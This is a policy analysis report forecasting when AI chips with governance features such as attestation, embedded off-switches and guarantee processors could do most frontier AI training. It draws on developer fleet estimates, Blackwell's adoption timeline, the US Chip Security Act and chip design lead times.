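Later models give clearer evidence that frontier training is moving to newer chips. Nvidia says a cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs completed several large training runs for OpenAI, and it presents GPT-5.5, which was out by May 2026, as a product of that infrastructure. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips.

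The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Huang's post could mean 100,000 GPUs or 100,000 racks. That many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, or about 18 million H100e, nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also described the run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs.

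Blackwell chips contributed to a leading OpenAI model about 12 months after the chips' first sales, and OpenAI apparently trained a leading model on Blackwell alone after about 14 months. The largest known run produced a model about 20 months after those first sales.

Blackwell may not do most of the world's frontier training, because Google relies mainly on TPUs and Anthropic uses a mix of Amazon's Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. A governance feature found only in Nvidia's chips could cover nearly all of OpenAI's training but miss much of Google's and Anthropic's.

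### Young fleets and new sites

Leading developers have very new fleets, which is the main reason to expect frontier training to switch to a new chip early. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them had at the end of 2024 and 2025, including rented chips. The last column is the share of each fleet added during 2025, assuming the developers kept all their older chips.

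| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5× | 78% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 3.8× | 73% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× | 82% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× | 75% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1× | 68% |
| Total | 1,464,000 | 6,141,000 | 4.2× | 76% |

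These estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies also use AI chips for search, advertising and other products. DeepMind's 2024 fleet could have been from 214,000 to 775,000 H100e. Epoch AI has better data for OpenAI, because OpenAI published its data-center power. In a second estimate, based on cloud spending, OpenAI's fleet grew from 506,000 to 1.64 million H100e, which would lower the share added in 2025 to 69%.

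The five developers together had between 38% and 51% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, depending on how long new chips took to install. Their combined fleet grew about 4.2-fold during the year, while the world's stock tripled. At 4.2-fold growth a year, chips added after the start date would make up half of a fleet in just under six months, compared with nine months at 2.5-fold, the growth rate of world sales. If all the chips these developers add are governed, half of their fleet would therefore be governed about three months sooner than at the slower rate.

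Frontier developers can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and increase their share by a third each year. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. Their growth would then have to slow to the pace of the whole industry.

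A developer can also reserve its newest chips for its largest run, which may be the stronger reason to expect an early switch. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, 100,000 GB200s equal about 253,000 H100e, or 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A fleet growing as fast as OpenAI's did that year adds this much in about five weeks. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s, about 13% of its AI lab's compute at the end of 2024. A developer could therefore do its largest run on governed chips while most of its fleet was still legacy chips.

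The largest sites are also new. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Prometheus site held the record in late May 2026, with about 760,000 H100e. It had no working compute in September 2025, so even its oldest chips had been running there for less than nine months.

But a new site can contain older chips. xAI added a second batch of 100,000 Hopper GPUs to its Colossus 1 data center in early 2025, when Nvidia was already selling Blackwell. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's fleet, which assumes that OpenAI added chips in the same mix as Nvidia's overall sales, implies that Blackwell supplied about 63% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. That is less than the 78% of its compute that OpenAI added during the year, because some of the added chips were Hoppers.

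Fast-growing developers may also take whatever chips they can get. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, it got roughly 200,000 Hoppers and only about 30,000 Blackwells. Some of the Hoppers had been running since September 2024.

### Hopper in December 2025

IFP's report of 7 December 2025 gives the best evidence for a slower switch. It estimated that by the end of that year, Hopper chips would have only about 54% as much installed computing power as Blackwell chips. Yet it found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including the top seven, mainly used Hoppers. IFP also knew of no published model trained on Blackwell.

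The evidence on models was out of date within four days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. OpenAI must have been training on GB200s for some time before that release. IFP was right about published models, but those models were a poor guide to which chips developers were using in December.

The cluster ranking was probably also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s running by October 2025. That is about 278,000 H100e, roughly as much computing power as Colossus 1 had, so Colossus 2 should have been near the top of any complete list of GPU clusters. IFP's figures for Colossus date from June 2025, when Hoppers still supplied over 70% of its compute.

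Still, the ranking is consistent with a real delay in building large Blackwell clusters. Nvidia sold about 300,000 Blackwell GPUs in its first quarter of large-scale sales, enough for three clusters of 100,000, but it had to divide them among many customers. A cluster that size also needs power, cooling and a network that lets the GPUs work on one model. Overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. Colossus 2's first GB200s started running about ten months after Blackwell sales began.

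New chips also need software that uses them well. In material on training benchmarks, Nvidia describes how software updates shorten training on hardware customers already have, so new chips start out below their full speed. IFP's industry contacts said companies weren't yet using Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic to speed up the training of large models. Earlier number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, according to an Epoch AI analysis that IFP cites. A governance feature would be one more thing for developers to test before trusting a new chip with an expensive run.

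A developer with working Hopper chips doesn't have to switch quickly to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. IFP estimates that the H200, the last major Hopper chip, does about 70% as much 8-bit training computation per dollar as the B300, a Blackwell chip. Nvidia claims a larger advantage for Blackwell. It says GB200 racks trained the largest model in an industry benchmark three times as fast as Hopper systems, with nearly twice the performance per dollar. Both comparisons matter mostly for deciding which chip to buy next. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on contracts lasting several years, so its older chips stay available after new ones arrive.

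These delays can account for the year between Blackwell's first sales and GPT-5.2. As an illustration, if installation took three months, training three, and testing and release two, about four months would remain for collecting enough racks and getting them to work together. Some of the year clearly passed after training ended.

For governance, when a model is trained matters more than when it is released. OpenAI released its first model apparently trained entirely on Blackwell about 14 months after Blackwell sales began, and its largest known Blackwell-trained model after about 20 months. Subtracting four or five months for training and release suggests that its largest runs moved to Blackwell roughly 10 to 16 months after sales began. Ampere and Hopper took 12 to 15 months to make up most of the installed Nvidia compute, so OpenAI seems to have switched about as fast as the installed stock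 usually does. It could in theory have switched much earlier, because these runs needed only a small share of its chips.

OpenAI may also have switched sooner than other Nvidia customers because it helps Nvidia plan its hardware and gets early access to new designs. A developer without that access could take several months longer to switch, particularly if it had just signed a contract for older chips.

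### Training that consists mostly of inference

These dates assume that training a model is one job on one kind of chip. Reinforcement learning, which now follows the initial training of most leading models, divides it into different kinds of work:

1. The model attempts a large number of tasks, such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem. These attempts are called rollouts.
2. A program or another model scores them.
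3. The developer adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely, then repeats the process with the updated model.

Rollouts are inference, the same kind of work as answering a user's request. Only the third step, adjusting the weights, resembles the initial training. A developer could therefore run the rollouts on old chips and do the third step on new ones.

Suppose a model takes 50 units of compute for initial training, 10 for weight updates in reinforcement learning, and 40 for rollouts. If only the rollouts run on legacy chips, governed chips do 60% of the work. If the developer triples the amount of reinforcement learning, rollouts take 120 units and governed chips do 80 of the 200 total units, or 40%. If rollouts were left out of the count, the governed share would be 100% in both cases.

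Rollouts should count as training compute, because the developer runs them to change the model's weights. By the same reasoning, answering customers' requests doesn't count, even if the developer later trains on some of the answers. Using an older model to generate practice data for a new one is harder to classify. It is also meant to improve the new model, but the developer may use the same data for several models.

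Old chips are better suited to rollouts than to initial training, because rollouts are inference, which usually depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. IFP finds that the H200 offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, so its age is less of a disadvantage in rollouts. H100e is therefore a poor guide to how much rollout work a chip does.

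The largest models may be an exception. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters needs two terabytes of memory for its weights alone. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* puts the memory of a standard H100, H200 or B200 server at 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes, compared with 14 to 20 for a rack of GB200s or GB300s. Splitting a model across several older servers is possible but slower. Nesov is an online commentator whose estimates of the leading models' sizes involve some guesswork, but the memory limit is real. It depends on how the chips are connected as well as on their age, since the B200 is from the same Blackwell generation as the GB200.

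IFP's industry contacts similarly estimated that, at normal commercial speeds, running a typical large model on H200s in standard servers costs 2.5 to 5 times as much as on Blackwell racks. The H200s' disadvantage mostly disappears when responses can be slow. Rollouts can often be slow, because no user is waiting and a developer can run thousands at once. But if a single rollout takes many hours, slow chips delay the next update to the model.

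Leading developers don't publish which chips run their rollouts. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, uses GB300 racks for work that includes reinforcement learning, according to Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. Developers with plenty of new chips might prefer to use them for all their rollouts. Being able to use old chips matters most when new ones are scarce, or when a developer wants to keep part of its training off governed hardware.

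### Runs on several sites

A training run can also span several sites, usually because no single site has enough power. The developer could add an older data center to a new one and train on two generations of chips together. If the sites have to exchange updates at the same time, the developer must give the slower chips less work or let the faster ones wait. Rollouts are easier to spread across sites because each attempt can run separately.

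Counting models by chip is harder when a training run uses more than one chip design. Under Epoch AI's rule, a model trained on two designs extends the frontier life of both, even if one did only 5% of the work. This rarely mattered in Epoch AI's data, which included only four such models, but judging by GPT-5.2, it could matter more from now on. Hopper could appear to have a long frontier life because developers keep using it for small parts of large runs. Measuring when chips with governance features take over therefore requires knowing each design's share of the computation, which developers rarely disclose.

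Combining old sites with new ones wouldn't easily let legacy chips supply most of a training run's compute. If a developer added 100,000 H100s to a run on 100,000 governed chips as powerful as the GB200, the run would have about 40% more compute on paper, and the governed chips would still supply 72% of the total. If the developer instead added all 200,000 Hoppers in Colossus 1, legacy chips would still supply only about 44%.

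## When could governed chips ship in volume, and what share of sales would they be?

OpenAI's largest training runs moved to Blackwell roughly 10 to 16 months after Nvidia began selling it, and governed chips might take about as long to reach such runs once they begin to ship in volume. Chips with some governance features already ship in volume, but chips with others probably won't until near the end of the decade, because no leading designer appears to have put those features into a chip yet.

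### Features that existing chips already support

Nvidia's H100 already had hardware for attestation, cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered. But Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, generally available since May 2026, offers attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, which have shipped in volume since around the start of 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program that customers install on their servers collects data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

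The remaining wait is for owners to switch the feature on. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's new requirement to use the free software applies to "neoclouds" outside the US, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would begin. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for non-compliance.

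CSET puts the accuracy of software location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be precise enough, since it could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is in Beijing, though not which building it is in. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that CSET also found these checks cost less than site inspections or sworn statements from companies.

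Even usage licences might not require new chips. Before proposing embedded off-switches, Petrie proposed a firmware off-switch that relies on security hardware already in the chip. He considers it the fastest way to get a hardware-backed off-switch, though a sophisticated attacker with physical access might defeat it. How soon licensing could start therefore depends partly on how much security a regulator requires.

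### Off-switches inside the next chips

Petrie presents embedded off-switches as an addition to upcoming generations of AI chips but gives no date. The wait could be short because the circuits are small and ordinary. Ten thousand licence-checking blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, and chip designers routinely insert circuits that other companies have designed.

The blocks would be harder to add than their size suggests, because they have to sit in the paths that data takes through the chip. If one path had no block, an attacker could rewrite a workload to use only that path. Petrie therefore recommends auditing the layout to confirm that every path passes through several blocks. He also suggests putting them in parts of the circuit where a small delay wouldn't slow the chip, and using several block designs in case one has a flaw. Each of these steps adds work before manufacturing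 can begin.

Someone also has to decide who will issue the licences. Petrie's main design builds the key for checking licences into the chip's wiring, so the matching signing key must exist before the factory makes the chip. He leaves open whether a national regulator or a group of countries should hold the signing key. Loading the checking key after manufacture would postpone the decision, but Petrie prefers wiring it in because that reduces the risk of someone loading the wrong key.

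No US law requiring such a feature is close to passing. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in the House of Representatives, plans to propose one in 2027, Infobae reports. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If Congress passed the law at the end of 2027 and designers waited until then to start work, chips with embedded off-switches might not ship in volume until 2030.

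### A purpose-built guarantee processor

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a small "guarantee processor" that monitors what an accelerator computes and checks it against a set of rules. An enclosure around the hardware reveals tampering or, in a stronger version, responds by permanently disabling the accelerator. Unlike an off-switch, which can only allow or block computation, a guarantee processor could confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed amount of compute without revealing the model.

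In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) set 2027 as a design goal, not a forecast, for having the system ready for large-scale deployment. They chose that date because companies plan to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 may still use that hardware.

By December 2026, it was almost certainly too late to meet the goal with a guarantee processor built into the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all leading designs would take one to four years from when manufacturers begin working on the feature. If they all began in January 2027, they would finish between January 2028 and January 2031. The shorter end of that range looks unrealistic for a new processor that has to read the accelerator's data, resist attack and allow outsiders to audit it.

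A retrofit could come sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card or the server's management controller with a version that includes a guarantee processor. A guarantee processor could also plug into an unused drive slot, since each tray in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks has eight drive slots. Owners could add these devices to accelerators they already have. Those accelerators would still be legacy chips because their silicon would not change. But an attacker could detach a separate device more easily, and Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently stops outside devices from reading the GPU's memory.

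Using governed chips in an international agreement would probably take longer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that countries would need a common standard, oversight of factories and a register of AI chips that lack the governance features. They expect an international body to adopt a makeshift standard quickly, using existing technology, but think suspicious governments may eventually insist on a new design.

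If governments can't agree on one design, each of two rival blocs could build its own guarantee processor. Every accelerator would contain both and shut down if their results didn't match. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. A guarantee processor that satisfies the US government could therefore ship years before one that China also trusts.

### From design decision to volume shipment

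Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. Petrie and Aarne cite unnamed sources who say that a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. This is thin evidence, but it fits how designers develop a large chip:

1. **Architecture.** The designers decide what circuits the chip needs and how they connect.
2. **Detailed design.** Engineers write and simulate the logic, then lay out the circuits. At the design freeze, they stop adding features and only correct mistakes.
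3. **Tape-out.** They send the finished layout to the factory, which makes the masks that print the circuits.
4. **Testing.** The first samples come back some months later. A serious fault can force the designers to revise the layout and wait for new samples.
5. **Ramp.** The factory increases production. Hopper took three quarters to go from 8% of the compute Nvidia sold to 70%.

Nvidia's Rubin chips taped out about a year before they shipped in volume. Jensen Huang said in August 2025 that they had taped out, and Nvidia was selling them by autumn 2026. If the whole process takes three years, architecture and detailed design take about two.

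A small addition doesn't need the full three years, because it can be added to a chip already in design, provided this happens before the freeze. Suppose the freeze comes six months before tape-out. If a designer approved embedded off-switches in January 2027 and their circuits were ready to use, they could ship in mid-2028 at the earliest. Since nobody has built a working prototype, 2029 is more realistic.

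The next table compares these lead times with the dates that designers announced in 2025. The assumed lead times, counted from January 2027, are three years for a guarantee processor and at least 18 months for an off-switch.

| Chip | Expected shipment | Embedded off-switches | Built-in guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | Already shipping | Too late | Too late |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | Too late | Too late |
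| AMD MI500 | 2027 | Too late | Too late |
| Amazon Trainium4 | No firm date | Probably too late | Too late |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | Possible if it ships late in the year | Probably too late |

Amazon was already developing Trainium4 in December 2025, so its main features were probably fixed by December 2026. Google usually reveals a new TPU less than a year before customers can rent it. By then the design is finished, so outsiders can't tell which future TPU could still be changed.

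These judgments would change if a designer had quietly started earlier. Nvidia could have unannounced governance circuits in Feynman. Missing a generation also means a shorter delay than it used to, because Nvidia now releases a new one about every year. A feature that misses Feynman might have to wait only until 2029.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Chip Security Act would probably speed up the use of existing features but not the arrival of new chips. House members introduced it in May 2025, and a committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. It was not yet law, and the final text was not public.

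In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the Act as an amendment to the defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that later changes were minimal, so the deadlines in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) are a reasonable guide. The last column assumes that the Act becomes law at the end of 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days after enactment | Late July 2027 |
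| It proposes regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| It issues a final rule and requires a security mechanism on exported chips | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| It assesses possible improvements | 2 years, then annually for three more | End of 2028 for the first assessment |
| It may require improved mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the assessment | End of 2030, counting from the first assessment |

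The requirement due within a year covers only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The Act also does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to a chip. Officials might still impose stronger requirements under the department's other export-control powers, which the Act leaves intact. But a chip designer has no reason to add new circuits just to meet the 2027 deadline.

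An exporter might not need electronic checks. Under Huizenga's text, periodic site audits count as a security mechanism, as do statements from trusted companies that all their chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms to require and could vary them by region and company. If it required only audits, the Act would produce no governed chips.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which could let a company move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also notes that the committee's March 2026 version extended the original bill's main deadline from 180 days to one year and made requiring improved mechanisms optional. Under the March version, the final rule had to make companies report chips they could no longer account for. Huizenga's June text loosened the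 Act further by making this something the rule "may include".

The Act applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and it exempts chips in the United States. It could therefore cover an old H100 that one Malaysian company sells to another, but it wouldn't cover an H100 that stays with its owner. The Commerce Department could waive the rules if foreign chips outside the rules were plentiful and the rules put too heavy a burden on American chipmakers.

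Other measures restrict who can get or use chips but add nothing to the hardware. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. In November 2026, the Commerce Department also restricted shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies had rented computing power, according to The Standard. If fewer chips go abroad as a result, a tracking rule limited to exports will cover a smaller share of sales.

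### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia resisted the idea of tracking its chips for most of 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In June, Huang told shareholders that smuggled chips were a dead end because a large data center needs continuing support from its suppliers (The Next Web, 2026). As late as October, Nvidia described the diversion of American chips as negligible compared with the computing power China already had.

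Foster, however, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", when they discussed the Act's technical requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. But Nvidia later decided to require location software, which makes it hard to argue that such checks are infeasible.

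Nvidia announced that decision in the week Congress was due to question Huang about export controls. It also said it supported restrictions on which chips can reach countries that raise national security concerns, and that it trusted Congress and the administration to set them. Supporting those restrictions is not the same as supporting an off-switch. The announcement covered only neoclouds outside the US, so an American company training a frontier model in the US would not have to install anything.

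### Who designs the new compute

A feature's coverage depends on how much of the world's new compute comes from the chip designers that adopt it. The table combines Voronoi's and Epoch AI's shipment estimates for the last quarter of 2025.

| Designer | Shipments (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 66% |
| Google | 0.98 million | 22% |
| Amazon, AMD and Huawei together | About 0.6 million | 13% |

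Google's share seems to have held steady since then. Its 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 would again be about 22% of the total if overall sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

Amazon's share is roughly 8% of all the compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's early estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Each chip does about two thirds as much 8-bit computation as an H100, so together they amount to about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI is less confident about Amazon than about any other designer it tracks. Amazon's largest known data centers set a minimum for its output, but estimates of the rest rely on indirect evidence.

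Huawei would have supplied about 6% of the roughly 13 million H100e sold in 2025 if it made 800,000 chips, the top of the analysts' range, and each equalled an H100. This overstates its share, because its chips are less capable than an H100. American designers therefore supplied at least 94% of the compute in these estimates, which leave out smaller designers, including other Chinese ones and companies such as Microsoft and Meta that make some chips for themselves.

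### Which chips each rule would cover

An export rule would not cover most new compute because most of it stays in the United States. In early 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters tracked by Epoch AI. If American designers send a quarter of their new compute abroad, an export rule covers at most about 24% of the world's new compute. The next table compares that with wider rules, assuming that every chip a rule covers has the feature switched on.

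| Rule or decision | Share of new compute |
|---|---|
| Export rule that allows audits, with half of the exported compute relying on them | 12% |
| Export rule that requires electronic checks | 24% |
| Nvidia puts the feature in all its chips | 66% |
| Nvidia and Google both do | 87% |
| US rule for every American-designed chip, wherever it goes | At least 94% |

The main result would hold even if the assumption about exports were quite wrong. Even if 40% of American-designed compute went abroad, an export rule would cover only about 38% of new compute. At any coverage of 50% or less, governed chips never make up most of the world's stock. An export rule would cover even less of frontier training, because the leading American developers' largest known sites are mostly in the United States.

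A domestic rule that applied only to sales would cover the chips Nvidia and AMD sell but miss those that Google and Amazon install in their own data centers. Epoch AI expected Google to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, which would bring some of Google's chips under a sales rule. The rule would cover the rest only if it applied when a chip enters service, whoever owns it.

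For attestation, Nvidia could reach its 66% almost immediately. Blackwell quickly took over most of its sales, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, Eastland reports. Nearly all the compute Nvidia now sells should therefore work with Fleet Intelligence's attestation, although in November the software covered at most about 1% of the chips Nvidia had shipped.

A feature that needs a new chip would take longer to reach the same share, because Nvidia would keep selling the previous generation while it ramped up production of the new one. If a governed Nvidia chip followed Hopper's path, coverage would be 5% in its first quarter, 28% in its second, 46% in its third and 57% in its fourth. If it followed Blackwell's faster path, coverage would be 27% in the first quarter and 50% in the second.

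Coverage wouldn't rise much further until other designers joined, and they may not all join at the same time. If Google's next open design came a year after Nvidia's, coverage would stay at or below 66% for that year, even if Nvidia put the feature in every chip it sold. A legal deadline would push designers to adopt the feature together, but a regulator would have to set it late enough for the slowest designer to meet it, which would also give buyers more time to stock up on legacy chips.

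## When would governed chips do most frontier training?

If a government or the main chip designers commit to embedded off-switches by the start of 2028, governed chips could do most frontier training by about mid-2031. With the same commitment date, the estimate is mid-2029 for features that existing chips already support, such as attestation, and mid-2033 for a built-in guarantee processor. These dates are this report's own calculations, not published forecasts, and readers can recalculate them with different inputs.

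### The inputs

The forecast starts from a decision date, when somebody commits to putting the feature on the chips that American frontier developers use. Nobody had done so by early December 2026; Nvidia's new rule covers only overseas neoclouds. In the central case, that date is January 2028, roughly when Congress might pass a bill like Foster's if it moved quickly.

The Chip Security Act offers a slower route. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes anti-tamper features and throttling as measures officials could later mandate under the Act. Under Huizenga's text, the mandate could come as late as the end of 2030 and would apply only to exported chips.

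| Input | Early | Central | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision date | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2030 |
| Decision to start date, existing feature | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Decision to start date, off-switch | 18 months | 2 years | 3 years |
| Decision to start date, guarantee processor | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| Coverage | 94% | 87% | 66% |
| Growth of sales and stock, per year | 2.5× | 2× | 1.3× |
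| Share of old chips retired each year | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ramp | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Sale to operation | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Start date to most frontier training | 10 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| Extra wait for frontier training if only Nvidia adopts the feature | – | – | 12 months |
| Time to switch on an existing feature, frontier training | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
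| Time to switch on an existing feature, whole stock | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The three coverage figures correspond to a US rule for every American-designed chip, adoption by Nvidia and Google, and adoption by Nvidia alone.

Growth of 2.5 times a year may not last until governed chips arrive. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) projected 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. He expected the stock to grow 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027. After that, he thought limits on wafer production would slow the growth in chip output from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. If chips also kept improving by his figure of 1.35 times a year, the computing power sold would grow about 1.7 times a year. The central case uses growth of 2 times a year, which is between that and the recent rate.

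The wait before new chips do most frontier training is estimated from past chip generations and already includes the ramp. OpenAI's largest runs moved to Blackwell roughly 10 to 16 months after sales began. The central case uses about 16 months because other developers lack OpenAI's early access to Nvidia's designs. The late case uses 24 months because the A100 trained just over half of new notable models in the second full year after its release.

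Frontier training might take even longer to switch if Nvidia acted alone. OpenAI, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI had about 55% of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025. If those three used only Nvidia chips and training were divided in the same proportions, about 91% of their training would have to move to governed chips before those chips did half of the total. Anthropic's use of some Nvidia chips would lower that share. The late case adds a year to allow for this, because H100s were in their third year of operation before they trained nearly all new notable models.

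Features that existing chips support need a different calculation, because owners can switch them on without waiting for new hardware. If Nvidia supplied two thirds of the compute sold in 2026 and sales grew 2.5-fold, Blackwell and newer Nvidia chips would make up about 57% of all compute sold by the end of 2026. Switching on attestation in nearly nine tenths of those chips would govern half of all the compute sold. The times needed to switch features on are assumptions, and they are shorter for frontier training because a few companies and their cloud providers run most of it.

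### The dates

For features that need new chips, the time from the start date until governed chips make up half of the stock is approximately:

**months = 12 × ln(c ÷ (c − 0.5)) ÷ (ln G + d) + half the ramp + months from sale to operation**

Here c is coverage, G is yearly growth and d is the share of chips that owners retire each year. The equation is the turnover formula solved for the halfway point, with time added for the ramp and installation. In the central case, the first term is 12 × 0.855 ÷ 0.793, or about 13 months. Half the ramp adds 4.5 months and installation adds 3, so the total is about 20 months. The total is 15 months in the early case and 59 in the late case.

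In the next table, "early" in a year means January to April, "mid" means May to August, and "late" means September to December.

| Feature | Governed chips provide | Early case | Central case | Late case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing feature, switched on | Most frontier training | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | Early 2033 |
| | Most of the stock | Early 2028 | Early 2030 | Early 2034 |
| Embedded off-switch | Most frontier training | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 | Early 2036 |
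| | Most of the stock | Late 2029 | Late 2031 | Late 2037 |
| Guarantee processor | Most frontier training | Late 2030 | Mid-2033 | Early 2038 |
| | Most of the stock | Early 2031 | Late 2033 | Late 2039 |

The early case requires almost every input to come out fast, and the late case requires almost every input to come out slow, so both are unlikely. The true median is probably later than the central case, which depends on a political decision that may never come. There is also a substantial probability that governed chips never do most frontier training. If the decision comes in 2030 and the other central inputs hold, each central date moves two years later.

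In the central case for chips with new circuits, governed chips start doing most frontier training about four months before they make up most of the stock. This lead may shrink by the 2030s. If the leading developers keep increasing their share of the world's compute, their chips will become most of the stock, and the two dates will be nearly the same.

If a governance feature already exists, chips using it could do most frontier training early, even without a law. Five companies do much of the world's frontier training, and they could agree with their cloud providers to switch on attestation. They can't bring an off-switch into use sooner this way until a chip designer has built one.

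### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time in the central case for off-switches. The last two columns show the effect in months.

| Input | Range | Most frontier training | Most of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision date | January 2027 to January 2030 | −12 to +24 | −12 to +24 |
| Time from decision to start date | 18 months to 3 years | −6 to +12 | −6 to +12 |
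| Coverage | 94% to 66% | 0 to +12 | −1 to +9 |
| Growth | 2.5× to 1.3× a year | No direct effect | −3 to +15 |
| Wait for frontier training | 10 to 24 months | −6 to +8 | None |
| Retirements, including failures | 20% to 0% a year | No direct effect | −1 to +2 |
| Accounting life | 3 to 6 years | None | None |

The start date has by far the largest effect, and more of its uncertainty comes from politics than from engineering. Coverage ranks second because low coverage can prevent a governed majority altogether, regardless of growth, although growth moves the stock date more within these ranges. For frontier training, the wait for developers to switch matters about as much as coverage.

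Chip failures barely affect the answer, and accounting life has no direct effect. The dispute about accounting lives would hardly matter even if they were a good guide to retirement. A 2.5-year life would imply retiring 40% of chips a year, and a five-year life 20%, but the faster rate would bring the central stock date only about two months closer.

Retirements would matter much more in a slow market. At growth of 1.3 times a year, retiring 20% of old chips a year instead of none would bring the date forward by about 17 months.

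### Published estimates of deployment time

The best-known estimate of development time comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The report estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to secure governance features against tampering. Ansari cites the same report for an estimate of a further four years for widespread deployment. Petrie and Aarne also estimate both development and deployment times.

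| Estimate | Development | Deployment or displacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, with the deployment time relayed by Ansari | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| Guarantee processor, inputs above | 3–5 years | 0.8–3 years | 3.8–8 years |

The last two totals are almost identical, mostly by coincidence. The inputs above include more time for designing a guarantee processor, because nobody had built one into a leading chip by late 2026. They include less time for displacement, because that period ends when governed chips do more than half of frontier training, whereas Petrie and Aarne's ends when the old chips are no longer useful for frontier training.

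The four-year deployment figure probably also reflects a higher standard than a bare majority. In the central case, governed chips would make up roughly 80% of the stock four years after the start date. Four years is reasonable if "sufficiently widespread" means a large majority, but too long if it means a bare majority, unless growth slows sharply or coverage is low.

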